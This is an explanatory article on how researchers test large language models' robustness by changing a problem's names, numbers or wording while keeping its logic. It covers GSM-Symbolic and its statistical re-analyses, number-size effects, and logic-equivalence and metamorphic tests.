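# Making problems harder without changing their logic: a robustness test for large language models

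## What stays fixed when a problem is made harder

To test a large language model's robustness, researchers change the names, numbers, wording or order in a problem but keep its logic, then check whether the model still solves it. The original question is called the base problem, and the altered versions are its variations. Many models solve one variation and fail the next. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classes this as a failure of robustness, meaning that performance looks adequate but is unstable.

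A problem about shrimps shows what can change and what cannot. A cook peels N1 shrimps a minute and sautés N2 shrimps in T minutes. How long does she need to peel and sauté TOTAL shrimps? Peeling takes TOTAL/N1 minutes. The pan holds N2 shrimps, so she cooks TOTAL/N2 batches of T minutes each, and the whole job lasts

TOTAL/N1 + (TOTAL/N2) × T minutes.

Suppose a cook peels 6 shrimp a minute, sautés them in batches of 30 that take 10 minutes each, and has 90 to prepare. Peeling takes 15 minutes and sautéing three batches takes 30, for a total of 45 minutes. If she instead peels 12 a minute, sautés batches of 45 in 17 minutes each, and has 180 to prepare, peeling still takes 15 minutes but sautéing four batches takes 68, for a total of 83 minutes.

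### Answer, steps and workload

The 90-shrimp and 180-shrimp versions have different correct answers, but their solution steps are the same. Each needs two divisions, one multiplication and one addition, in the same order. The workload, meaning the amount of computation or the number of steps that a correct solution needs, is only partly the same. Both versions take four operations, but 4 × 17 is a harder product than 3 × 10, and 180/45 is a less familiar quotient than 90/30.

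Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, offer a way to put a number on part of that difference. They take every whole number that appears as a numeral in the problem text and add up the base-10 logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n).

Each extra digit adds about one to the sum, γ. The researchers expect more errors with large numbers because models often split long numbers into several tokens and because large numbers probably appear less often in training text. The 90-shrimp version has a γ of 5.21 and the 180-shrimp version 6.22, a difference of about one extra digit spread over four numbers. The measure is crude, since it rates 10 as harder than 9 even though multiplying by 10 is easier, but it does reflect that changing the numbers can make a problem harder without changing any of the steps.

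Other kinds of change hold other things fixed.

| Change | Correct answer | Solution steps | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the shrimp problem | same | same | same |
| New cook, new food | same | same | same |
| New numbers | usually changes | same | may rise |
| Turning a premise into its contrapositive | same | one extra inference | slightly higher |
| One more disk in the Tower of Hanoi | changes | same rules, longer sequence | roughly doubles |

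*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the contrapositive. "All birds can fly" and "Tweety is a bird" together imply that Tweety can fly. If the rule is changed to "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", the conclusion still follows, because the two rules are true in exactly the same circumstances. But a solver has to turn the new rule around before using it, which makes the reasoning slightly longer.

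Careless rewording can even change the correct answer. In another of the paper's examples, the premise "My car has four wheels" supports the conclusion that the speaker owns a car. If "vehicle" replaces "car" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, since the vehicle might be a quad bike. A model that then changes its answer has reasoned correctly, but a test scored against the old answer would mark it wrong.

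Making a puzzle bigger leaves the least fixed, since only the rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks take at least 7 moves, and ten disks take at least 1,023.

### A loose word

Researchers call nearly all of these changes "logic-preserving" or something similar, but they mean different things by it. Zhou and colleagues use the term strictly, to mean logical equivalence. Two formulas are logically equivalent if they have the same truth value under every interpretation, so replacing a premise with an equivalent one cannot change what follows from the full set of premises. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) uses "logic-invariant" in much the same way, for predictions that should stay the same across logically equivalent versions of a problem.

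Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), whose paper *LPDS* is the source of the shrimp problem's exact number ranges, use the phrase more broadly. LPDS stands for logic-preserving difficulty scaling, a method for finding the variations that a given model fails, and they describe all the fillings of one problem as "logically equivalent". The two shrimp problems share a procedure, but they are not equivalent on the strict definition because one answer is 45 and the other is 83. Song and colleagues include both senses. They apply "logic-preserving" to changes that keep a task "semantically the same", such as shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question or renaming a character, and they also discuss variants of math problems that researchers make by drawing new numbers.

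A *logic-preserving* change to a problem keeps the same sequence of solution steps, though the numerical answer may change. An *answer-preserving* change keeps the same correct answer. Either kind of change may alter the amount of work needed to solve the problem.

Separating these three matters because most disputes over such tests are about which of them the testers really held fixed. In the best-known case, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) saw accuracy fall on *GSM-Symbolic*, a set of variations on school math problems, and suspected that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the old and new questions and found that the new ones were systematically larger, so the workload had changed even though the steps had not.

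Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed that more of the new answers were three digits long. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, since models such as Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, did calculations of that size almost without error when given nothing else to do. But that check doesn't show whether a model that can multiply on its own also multiplies reliably in the middle of a word problem. They also checked the equations in one model's written solutions, and about 98% of those on the new problems were right. This suggests that any single calculation is likely to be right, but an error is more likely in a problem that needs four.

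Tests that add a distractor, text that should not affect the answer, have a different problem, which is that the added text may change the correct answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a rerun on newer models, attributes most of the drop in accuracy to added text that a sensible reader might also have used in the calculation.

### What a symbolic template is

The shrimp problem with its four letters is the core of a *symbolic template*: a problem with slots for names and numbers, rules on what may fill them, and a worked solution in terms of the slots. Mondorf and colleagues formalize the idea, and with the rules written out it goes as follows. Start from a problem text. Let S be the set of slots, each covering one or more consecutive tokens; everything outside the slots stays word for word as it was. Each slot s has a list V_s of allowed values. A filling v picks one value v_s from each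 list, and a set of constraints C says which combinations may occur together. If p(v) is the text that results from the filling v, the set of valid variations is

P = { p(v) : v_s ∈ V_s for every slot s in S, and v satisfies C }.

The worked solution is then a function g that gives the correct answer g(v) for each filling v. This is appealing largely because nobody has to solve the variations one by one.

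In the shrimp template, N1 ranges over the whole numbers from 4 to 15, N2 over the multiples of five from 20 to 50, T over the whole numbers from 5 to 20, and TOTAL over the multiples of ten from 60 to 200. Two more slots hold the cook's name and the food. N1 and N2 must each divide TOTAL, so that the cook always makes whole batches. This constraint reduces the possible combinations of the four numbers from 20,160 to 2,096. A total of 110 never occurs, for example, because no permitted value of N2 divides it. With twenty names and ten foods, this one grade-school problem would have 419,200 variations.

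The constraints rule out so many combinations that Mirzadeh and colleagues had to widen the number ranges slightly to get enough valid problems from each template. This bears on the dispute about workload because it introduced larger numbers, though no one set out to make the arithmetic harder.

A template guarantees the same steps only if its author has chosen the slots well. Mondorf and colleagues found templates for engineering problems in which one slot changed the question itself. Depending on that slot's value, the solver had to find either the largest load a rod could bear given a permitted stretch or the stretch under a given load. The researchers split such templates in two.

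A subtler flaw remains in the grade-school set, where fillings of the same template can require different knowledge. In one template, a child repeatedly copies out a writing system, and the solver has to count the letters. One filling reads "arabic abjad (with 28 letters)", while another reads just "the alphabet", so the solver has to recall that it has 26. The steps are otherwise identical, but a model could fail the second version because it lacks that knowledge, so the failure is weaker evidence of unstable reasoning than a failure on the shrimp problem would be.

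### How such tests are run and scored

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers use to compare models. The shrimp problem comes from GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), which Karl Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. It has 7,473 questions for training and 1,319 for testing, all solvable by someone who knows the four arithmetic operations.

Because GSM8K is public and popular, its test questions may have ended up in the text that developers use to train their models. The presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data is called *contamination*. It inflates scores, which is one reason to test models on variations. How well a variation guards against contamination depends on what the tester holds fixed. A model that has memorized "45" will get the 180-shrimp version wrong, but if the 90-shrimp version is merely reworded, 45 is still correct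 and the memory may still help. New numbers are therefore a better check on memorization, though they can also change the workload. Zhou and colleagues defend answer-preserving tests by arguing that memorized samples aren't enough to keep a model's verdicts consistent across many different rewrites. That seems plausible for a large set of rewrites, but much less so for one or two.

Most of these tests use *chain-of-thought* prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. The tester usually puts a few solved examples before the question. Mirzadeh and colleagues used eight, and Mondorf and colleagues used five. A short script then extracts the final number from the response and compares it with g(v). The written steps also let a researcher see whether a wrong answer came from a multiplication mistake or from a plan that made no sense.

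How the model chooses each token also matters. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. Under *greedy decoding* it always takes the most probable one, so in principle the same prompt yields the same response every time. Under *sampling* it draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random sampling is. At 1 the model's own probabilities apply, and as the temperature falls towards 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

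Greedy decoding rules out random token choice as the reason a model solves the 90-shrimp version but fails the 180-shrimp version. With sampling, the same model might fail the 90-shrimp version on a second try, so a tester has to repeat each question before attributing the failure to the larger numbers. Greedy decoding is not always available. Mirzadeh and colleagues could not control decoding for OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, whose responses to an identical prompt varied, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports that many reasoning models accept only a temperature of 1.

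Researchers often report the effect of a change as an *odds ratio*. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, p/(1 − p), so a model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. The odds ratio is the odds after the change divided by the odds before it. If new numbers in the problems cut the odds from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 1, the ratio is 0.5 and accuracy has fallen to about 67%. A ratio of 1 means the change had no effect, and a ratio below 1 means correct answers became less likely.

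The same odds ratio can mean very different drops in accuracy. For a model that starts at 98%, halving the odds lowers accuracy by only two percentage points. The ratios in the two studies also compare different things. Długosz and colleagues compare variations with their base problems. Mondorf and colleagues give each variation a difficulty score, which estimates how likely a given model is to fail it, and measure how the odds change when that score rises by one standard deviation.

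### Variations nobody tested

Mondorf and colleagues worry about models that carry out tasks with minimal human oversight. A developer who checks every answer can tolerate a model that fails on odd combinations of numbers, but here nobody may check the results. Users also supply whatever names and quantities their work involves, and most of those combinations have never been tested.

Random testing can miss rare failures. Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 variations from each template, which is a reasonable number for estimating average accuracy. But if a model fails on 1% of a template's variations, 50 random draws will include no failures about 60% of the time. The model would then seem reliable on that template, yet still get about 100 answers wrong in 10,000 uses. LPDS searches for failing variations instead of sampling variations at random.

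The newer models in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, handle grade-school arithmetic robustly. But at least on questions of logic, there is still a gap between solving a problem and solving its variations. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on a set of questions and on reformulations of them. Changing a sentence to the passive voice caused most models little trouble, but rewriting the logic caused more. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini stayed consistent under double negation 84.6% of the time. It answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but its consistency across whole families of reformulations was only 60.3%. The larger GPT-5.4 also scored 98.9% on the base questions, but its consistency was 86.6%, a difference that the base questions alone could not have revealed.

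## Drawing random variations from a template

The simplest test of this kind fills a template at random. A tester chooses some base problems, writes a symbolic template for each, draws a few dozen valid fillings, and compares a model's accuracy on the resulting problems with its accuracy on the base problems. Since the solution steps are the same, a model that has learned them should do about equally well on both.

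Writing the templates takes most of the effort. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote 100 of them for GSM-Symbolic, each from a GSM8K test question. They used scripts to confirm that none of the original names or numbers remained in the fixed text, that the original values met the template's conditions, and that the worked solution produced the original answer from those values. They then read ten random variations of each template. After testing the models, the researchers also reviewed every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, in case the question itself was flawed.

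### GSM-Symbolic

They drew 50 variations from each of 100 templates and arranged the 5,000 questions into 50 test sets, each with one variation of every template. The sets therefore contained the same 100 problems with different names and numbers. The researchers tested 25 models on all 50 sets, mostly open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, along with four from OpenAI. The results were published in October 2024, when these models were current, and they matter now mainly because of the debate they started.

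Scores varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, and the gap was about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Most models also did worse on the variations than on the base problems. The researchers found that the base score was on the high side of the 50 set scores for 21 of the 25 models, often by more than one standard deviation. When they changed only the names, average accuracy stayed close to the base score. Changing the numbers lowered average accuracy and widened the spread of scores.

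Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one reason for the drop. They also concluded more broadly that the models match a question to similar ones in their training data and reproduce the steps they find there. They called this "sophisticated pattern matching rather than true logical reasoning".

They then made the problems longer. In one template, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. In the P1 ("plus one") version, the rate falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The P2 version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers the cost to $18. Mondorf and colleagues, in an appendix to their LPDS paper, call these added clauses irrelevant, but each one adds a step to the calculation and changes the answer, so P1 and P2 are not logic-preserving. A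 separate set, GSM-NoOp, does add irrelevant text.

| Model | Base problems | Variations | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 23.3% | 8.9% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

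The weaker models lost far more accuracy to the extra clauses than to new names and numbers, while o1-preview hardly lost any. Mirzadeh and colleagues noted that accuracy fell faster with each added clause and varied more between test sets. They took both as signs that pattern matching gets harder on longer problems. But occasional slips would produce much the same results. A solver that gets each operation right 95% of the time solves 81% of four-step problems and 66% of eight-step ones, even if it understands all of them.

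### Counting a problem only if every version is right

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to harder problems eight months before GSM-Symbolic. The researchers rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, as short programs. Each program draws random inputs, writes the question and computes the answer. Running all the programs once produces a *snapshot*, with one new version of each problem. The researchers keep the programs private and planned to release three new snapshots every quarter, so that models could not be trained on the test problems.

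One problem asks for the probability that the two E's in SIXTEEN are not side by side after the letters are shuffled. The answer is 5/7, and for any string of n letters with exactly two E's it is (n − 2)/n. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved the original problem but only one of the three new versions of it.

Srivastava and colleagues gave credit for a problem only if the model solved the original and all three snapshots, rather than averaging over versions. The *reasoning gap* is the percentage of solved originals for which the model doesn't get credit under this rule. GPT-4 solved 1,299 originals but only 541 in every version, a gap of 58.35%. This was the smallest gap among the models tested, and the largest was 80.31%. But the figure understates GPT-4's losses. The researchers could find no way to vary 239 of the 541 problems, so the snapshots of those problems were identical to the originals. Of the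 1,060 solved problems that did change, GPT-4 solved only 302, or 28%, in every version.

A strict rule can make ordinary unreliability look like memorization. Suppose a model gets any version of a problem right 75% of the time, independently of the others. With three snapshots, it will lose 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the problems it originally solved, without having memorized anything. But the gap would be only 25% with one snapshot and would keep growing as snapshots were added. Srivastava and colleagues found that a single snapshot already produced nearly the full gap, so models tended to fail the same problems each time rather than failing at random.

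It is still unclear why the models failed the new versions. They answered without chain-of-thought prompting, and the researchers expected the gap to shrink with better prompts. Some of the new versions were also much harder. In one original problem, two spinners have single-digit labels, and the solver has to find the probability that their product is a two-digit even number. The program can change these to five-digit labels and ten-digit products. It can also add numbers to a spinner that is still described as having four sections. GPT-4 answered "no solution" to all three new versions, and the researchers concluded that its correct answer to the original had been spurious. But "no solution" was a reasonable reply if the question contradicted itself.

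Hong, Wu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, took more care to control difficulty. Their benchmark, RV-Bench, has 230 question programs, half based on MATH and half on programming puzzles from the website LeetCode that they rewrote as math problems. Each program supplies five variations, and the researchers adjusted the number ranges by hand to keep the difficulty close to the original's. All 33 models they tested still did worse on the variations. On the MATH half, GPT-4o fell from 83.5% to 76.7%, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 97.4% to 92.5%.

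When numbers are drawn at random, it is hard to match the original problem's difficulty, even for someone who is trying. One original uses a right triangle with legs of 10 and 24, so the hypotenuse is exactly 26. The program draws both legs at random from 5 to 30, so the hypotenuse is rarely a whole number. With legs of 16 and 10 it is √356, and the solver has to take a root and round. Hong and colleagues offer some reassurance, reporting that calculation errors did not increase significantly across the benchmark.

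They also counted the problems where a model solved the original but at most one of the five variations, which is roughly what would happen if the model had memorized the answer. On the MATH half, this happened on about 6% of problems for each of GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Memorization, if there was any, does not account for most of what these models could do.

### Fifty variations are not fifty questions

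GPT-4o solved all five variations of 57% of the MATH problems in RV-Bench. If its 76.7% accuracy had applied independently to each variation, it would have solved all five for only 0.767⁵, or 27%, of the problems. Its successes and failures cluster by template, which makes sense because a model that can find the hypotenuse of one triangle can probably find it for another.

This clustering matters for the statistics of every test in this family. Let ρ be the correlation between a model's results on two variations of the same template. For estimating how well a model does on problems in general, n variations of one template are worth about

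n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. If ρ is 0.5, 50 variations are worth about two questions, and so are 1,000. Drawing more variations gives a better estimate of how the model does on that template, but only more templates can show how it does on others.

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov were the first to press the statistical point against GSM-Symbolic, in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They began with the spread of scores. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p. On sets of 100 questions, its scores will then have a standard deviation of

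√(100 × p × (1 − p))

percentage points. At Gemma2-9B's average of 79% that is about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be some 18 points apart. The actual difference was a little over 12. The spread that had surprised Mirzadeh and colleagues was smaller than this simple calculation predicts, probably because every set uses the same 100 templates and the model reliably solves some of them.

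The same formula explains why the spread grew on the longer problems. The standard deviation is largest when p is 50%, so it rises as accuracy falls toward that level. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82% to 65% on P1, and the formula predicts that its standard deviation would rise from 3.8 to 4.8 points. The observed standard deviation rose from 3.4 to 5.4. Scores for o1-preview, whose accuracy stayed above 90%, varied by only about 2 points at every length.

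To test the drop in accuracy, Mirzadeh and colleagues checked whether the 50 set scores differed from the base score, which they treated as exact. But the base score comes from only 100 questions, and at 87% accuracy its standard error is more than 3 points. Using a test that allows for this, the ICLR Blogposts analysis found a significant difference for only four of the 25 models. Three did worse on the variations, and one, Llama3-8B, did better. Comparing seven less closely related models as a group gave weak evidence of a general decline.

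Two of those four results are doubtful for another reason. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version have different base scores but identical scores on the variations, down to the standard deviation. The same is true of the two Llama3-8B models. Two models are very unlikely to match that closely, so someone may have copied a row by mistake. The doubtful results include the largest apparent fall in the study, Gemma-7B's from 50% to 25.6%.

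In reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that a student who understands a problem solves it every time, whatever the characters are called, rather than with probability 0.8. A true reasoner that gets the original right should therefore get every renamed version right, and Gemma2-9B did not. This is their best argument, because changing names doesn't change the arithmetic. It shows that the model falls short of the ideal, but not why. The researchers also accept that people make occasional slips, though they expect these to be very rare on such easy problems.

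### A model with a term for each template

The critics had only the published averages to work with. In May 2026, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez ran 20 of the 25 models again, leaving out OpenAI's four and one they could not get to run, and analyzed the answers question by question. They used a *mixed model*, a regression that allows for clustering. In the usual notation it is

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

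and written out in full it is

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × Variant + u_Id.

Variant is 0 for a base problem and 1 for a variation. u_Id is how easy a template is for the language model under test. The method assumes that these values follow a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary. β₁ is therefore the effect of moving from a base problem to a variation of the same template, and e^β₁ is the odds ratio.

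The researchers used a *bootstrap* to judge how far chance could have moved that ratio. They drew a new set of templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and kept each template's base problem and variations together. Then they fitted the model again, and repeated this up to 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting ratios gives a confidence interval. Resampling single questions would have treated the 50 variations of a template as separate evidence and made the interval too narrow.

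Differences in difficulty between templates were much larger than the effect of changing from the base problem to a variation. Gemma2-9B's odds of answering correctly were about 24 times as high on a template one standard deviation easier than average as on an average template, while changing from the base problem to a variation multiplied the odds by 0.43. The larger Gemma2-27B got either every version right or every version wrong on 56 of the 100 templates, so testing 50 variations of each of those templates gave the researchers no more information than testing one.

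Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variations, and none did significantly better. With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one false positive is expected by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, only the drop for Microsoft's Phi-2, from 60% to 39.7%, remained significant. Gemma-7B, which had shown the largest drop in the original study, now scored 48% on the base problems and 47.7% on the variations. Długosz and colleagues think such differences between the studies are most likely due to changes in the downloadable models since 2024, as the original study did not record exact versions.

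The other 12 models are not necessarily robust. The confidence interval for Gemma2-27B's odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.81, so its odds of a correct answer may have fallen sharply or nearly doubled. And 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variations, though some only slightly. But all the models answered the same 100 base problems, and if those happen to be easier than their variations, every model would score lower.

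### Larger numbers

There is good reason to think the base problems were easier. Długosz and colleagues collected every whole number in the two sets of questions and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two sets in the share of numbers below any given value. The gap was 0.12, meaning that at some value the share was 12 percentage points higher for the base problems than for the variations. With this many numbers, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times.

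The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues chose to illustrate their method has the same flaw. The original question involves 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls, but the template allows only totals from 100 to 500 toys and from 85 to 200 bouncy balls, so it can never generate the original. The ICLR Blogposts article measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes in additions of different lengths, and estimated from this that the model would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges that fit the original. The model's accuracy drop on the whole benchmark was only slightly larger than this difference.

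To separate number size from other factors, Długosz and colleagues used their digit-load measure γ, which is about 5.2 for the 90-shrimp problem and 6.2 for the 180-shrimp problem. A difference of 1 in γ means that the product of the numbers in one problem is ten times as large as in the other. Here the products are about 162,000 and 1.65 million.

They then added γ to the regression for the eight models that had changed significantly. For four of them, a higher γ was associated with significantly more errors. The odds ratio for Phi-3.5-mini was 0.74. If that is the effect of one unit of γ, going from the 90-shrimp problem to the 180-shrimp problem would cut the model's odds of a correct answer by about a quarter. With γ included, the difference between base problems and variations was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

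The adjustment did not eliminate those differences, however. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio for variations rose from 0.33 to 0.59, but that of Google's small Gemma-2B rose only from 0.42 to 0.49. Gemma-2B's result was no longer statistically significant, but such a small change hardly suggests that larger numbers were the whole cause. With one base problem per template, the data can't separate the effect of larger numbers from that of variation very precisely.

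A more direct way to study number size is to vary it deliberately. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, wrote 250 templates from GSM8K training questions and drew 1,000 variations of each with numbers up to 99, and another 1,000 with numbers up to 9,999. The open model Llama-3.1-70B solved 97.2% of the original questions, 88.8% of the small-number variations and 52.1% of the large-number ones. Memorization may explain part of the first drop, since models often train on the original questions. The second drop is between two sets of new questions with the same steps, so number size is the obvious explanation.

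They also sorted the mistakes automatically. A second language model rewrote each wrong solution with letters in place of numbers, and a script checked whether the resulting formula was correct. If it was, the mistake was in the calculation. On average across six models, calculation mistakes made up 25% of errors on the original questions and 72% on the large-number variations. But wrong formulas also became more common, rising from 9.9% of all solutions to 19.2%. These shares are approximate because the rewriting succeeded only about 90% of the time. Still, large numbers seem to affect more than the arithmetic, so adjusting for number size may remove some reasoning errors along with the calculation mistakes.

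### Changing the prompt

Długosz and colleagues changed the eight solved examples before each question to look for the causes of the remaining drops. The original solutions are written in running prose. A simple natural-language format puts each calculation on its own line, and a structured one first lists the given quantities and what the solver has to find. In two further formats, the model writes a short Python program, with or without such a list, so that the computer does the arithmetic.

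With the simple natural-language format, the drop remained significant for only two of the eight models, Phi-2 and Gemma-2B, and with the structured one, only for Phi-2. With the simple code format, only Phi-3.5-mini still had a significant drop, and with the structured code format, no model did. The researchers used these patterns and the analysis of number size to suggest what had gone wrong in each model.

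| Model | Base problems → variations | Drop after adjusting for number size | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% → 39.7% | still significant | weak arithmetic |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0% → 12.0% | not significant | losing track of which number belongs to what |
| Gemma2-9B | 69.0% → 61.1% | still significant | patterns learned in training |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% → 75.1% | still significant | patterns learned in training |
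| Llama3-8B | 55.0% → 47.4% | still significant | difficulty following a format while solving |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% → 79.4% | not significant | larger numbers |
| Gemma-7B-it | 31.0% → 22.8% | not significant | larger numbers |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.0% → 27.5% | not significant | larger numbers |

Phi-2's drop remained with both natural-language formats but disappeared when the model wrote programs, and large numbers no longer lowered its accuracy then either. Gemma-2B's drop disappeared when the examples listed each quantity beside its description, perhaps because the list helped it keep track of the quantities. The new natural-language formats themselves lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy on the base problems from 55% to 21% and then 16%, and the model often returned nothing. Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, a model specialized in mathematics, had a significant drop only with the original examples,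 and number size did not account for it. The only explanation the researchers could find for these two was the one Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed for all 25.

These diagnoses are plausible guesses, and the researchers present them as hypotheses. They depend on which of 40 comparisons crossed the significance threshold, and a drop that misses the threshold in one format is not necessarily reliably smaller than a drop that crosses it in another. Individual responses do not always fit the diagnoses either. One question asks what Liam pays for a car from 3 PM to 9 PM if the first hour is free, the second costs $13 and each later hour costs twice as much as the second. Phi-2 kept doubling the price every hour and continued past the fortieth hour. It failed to follow the problem, although the researchers judged its reasoning to be largely intact.

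The re-analysis does establish that an average drop across many models can have several causes, and that the drop on GSM-Symbolic is weak evidence for any one of them. Długosz and colleagues add that arithmetic mistakes should not count as failures of reasoning, though a user who needs the right total may not care about the distinction.

### What random draws can and cannot find

Random sampling works well for estimating a model's average accuracy, provided there are enough templates. The tester doesn't need to know the model's weak points and can easily calculate the likely error. However, the average depends on how the tester fills the slots. If every permitted combination is equally likely, the average may not match the accuracy real users get, since some combinations may come up more often in their problems.

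Fifty draws can easily miss a rare failure. Even if one turns up, it lowers the model's score on a 5,000-question benchmark by only 0.02 percentage points, too little for a reader to notice. Drawing more variations helps only slowly, because the model already handles most of the combinations drawn. A search such as LPDS instead uses information it gathers about the model to choose which combinations to try.

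## Rewriting a problem without changing its answer

Changing the numbers in a problem changes the arithmetic as well as the answer, which makes the drop on GSM-Symbolic hard to interpret. Another kind of test keeps all the facts in a problem and changes only how the text states them. The correct answer stays the same, and larger numbers can't explain a drop in accuracy. The drop could still come from extra work, because a solver may have to untangle the new wording before starting on the problem.

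### Rules of equivalence

These tests repeatedly use three rules for producing logically equivalent statements. In the table, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" (allowing both), and → means "if … then".

| Rule | Form | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | P → Q becomes ¬Q → ¬P | If it is raining, the ground is wet. | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. |
| Double negation | P becomes ¬¬P | The ground is wet. | It is not the case that the ground is not wet. |
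| De Morgan | ¬(P ∧ Q) becomes ¬P ∨ ¬Q | It is not both cold and wet. | Either it is not cold or it is not wet. |

De Morgan's second law rewrites a negated "or" statement, turning ¬(P ∨ Q) into ¬P ∧ ¬Q. Researchers can also use such rules to produce training examples, as in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*.

A tester can check a rewrite with a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The tester has it search for a situation in which one version is true and the other false. If there is none, the two are equivalent. The rain example has only four possible situations, and both versions are false in the same one, when it rains and the ground stays dry. If the rewrite had been "If the ground is wet, it is raining", the solver would have found a counterexample, such as wet ground without rain.

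Statements about "all" and "some" are harder to check because they can range over infinitely many things, and no program can settle every such case. The LGMT software by Zhou and colleagues uses Z3, a solver from Microsoft. When users add a rewriting rule, the software applies it to five sample problems and rejects the rule if Z3 can't confirm that each rewritten problem is equivalent to the original. That should catch most mistakes, though five samples don't prove that a rule always works.

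Equivalent statements can differ in how much work they take. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* pairs 350 base questions with four rewrites each. GPT-5.4-mini answered both the base question and its De Morgan version correctly every time, but it answered both the base question and its contrapositive version correctly only 72.4% of the time. The model has to turn a contrapositive rule around before using it, as in the Tweety example.

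Stacked negations gave the larger GPT-5.4 the most trouble. In one question, three negations precede the statement that cats are mammals, and the model has to say whether the result is true. It is false, because two of the negations cancel and one remains. GPT-5.4 got every version right in 50% of these families, and in 94% when the testers set its reasoning effort to high. This suggests that the negations added work that the model could do with more reasoning. But the same setting cut its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions and was wrong each time.

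### Testing for consistency

Software engineers often have to test programs whose correct output they don't know. One way to do this is *metamorphic testing*, in which they compare a program's outputs on related inputs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 still knows that it equals the sine of π − 0.7. If a program returns clearly different values for the two, it must have a bug.

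LGMT, short for logic-grounded metamorphic testing, does this with language models. Zhou and colleagues start from a source case, made up of premises and a conclusion, and rewrite part of it to get a follow-up case. The model labels the conclusion of each case true, false or unknown. If f(x) is the model's label for case x, the test requires that

f(source) = f(follow-up)

and counts any difference as a violation. Nobody has to know which label is correct.

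The researchers defined 20 kinds of rewrite and generated 76,298 pairs from three logic benchmarks. They tested six models on 3,091 of them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the lowest violation rate, at 20.8% of pairs, and DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest, at 29.4%. The rate depended heavily on which part of the problem had changed.

| What changes | Example | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "TikTok has chat features or video features" gains "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |
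| Names | "TikTok is a social media application" becomes "a has property P" | 33.1% |
| Form of a statement | "All social media applications have…" becomes "For every application, either it is not a social media application, or it has…" | 24.8% |
| Set of premises | The premises appear in a new order, or one appears twice | 16.3% |

Added workload probably doesn't explain the top two rows. Seeing that five times five isn't one takes almost no effort, and renaming leaves every step of the reasoning in place. But renaming does remove useful background knowledge. A model may know enough about TikTok to guess the answer without following the premises, but it knows nothing about an object called *a*. In one case, a model correctly judged a conclusion about a text-summarization system to be true, then switched to "unknown" when letters replaced the descriptive words.

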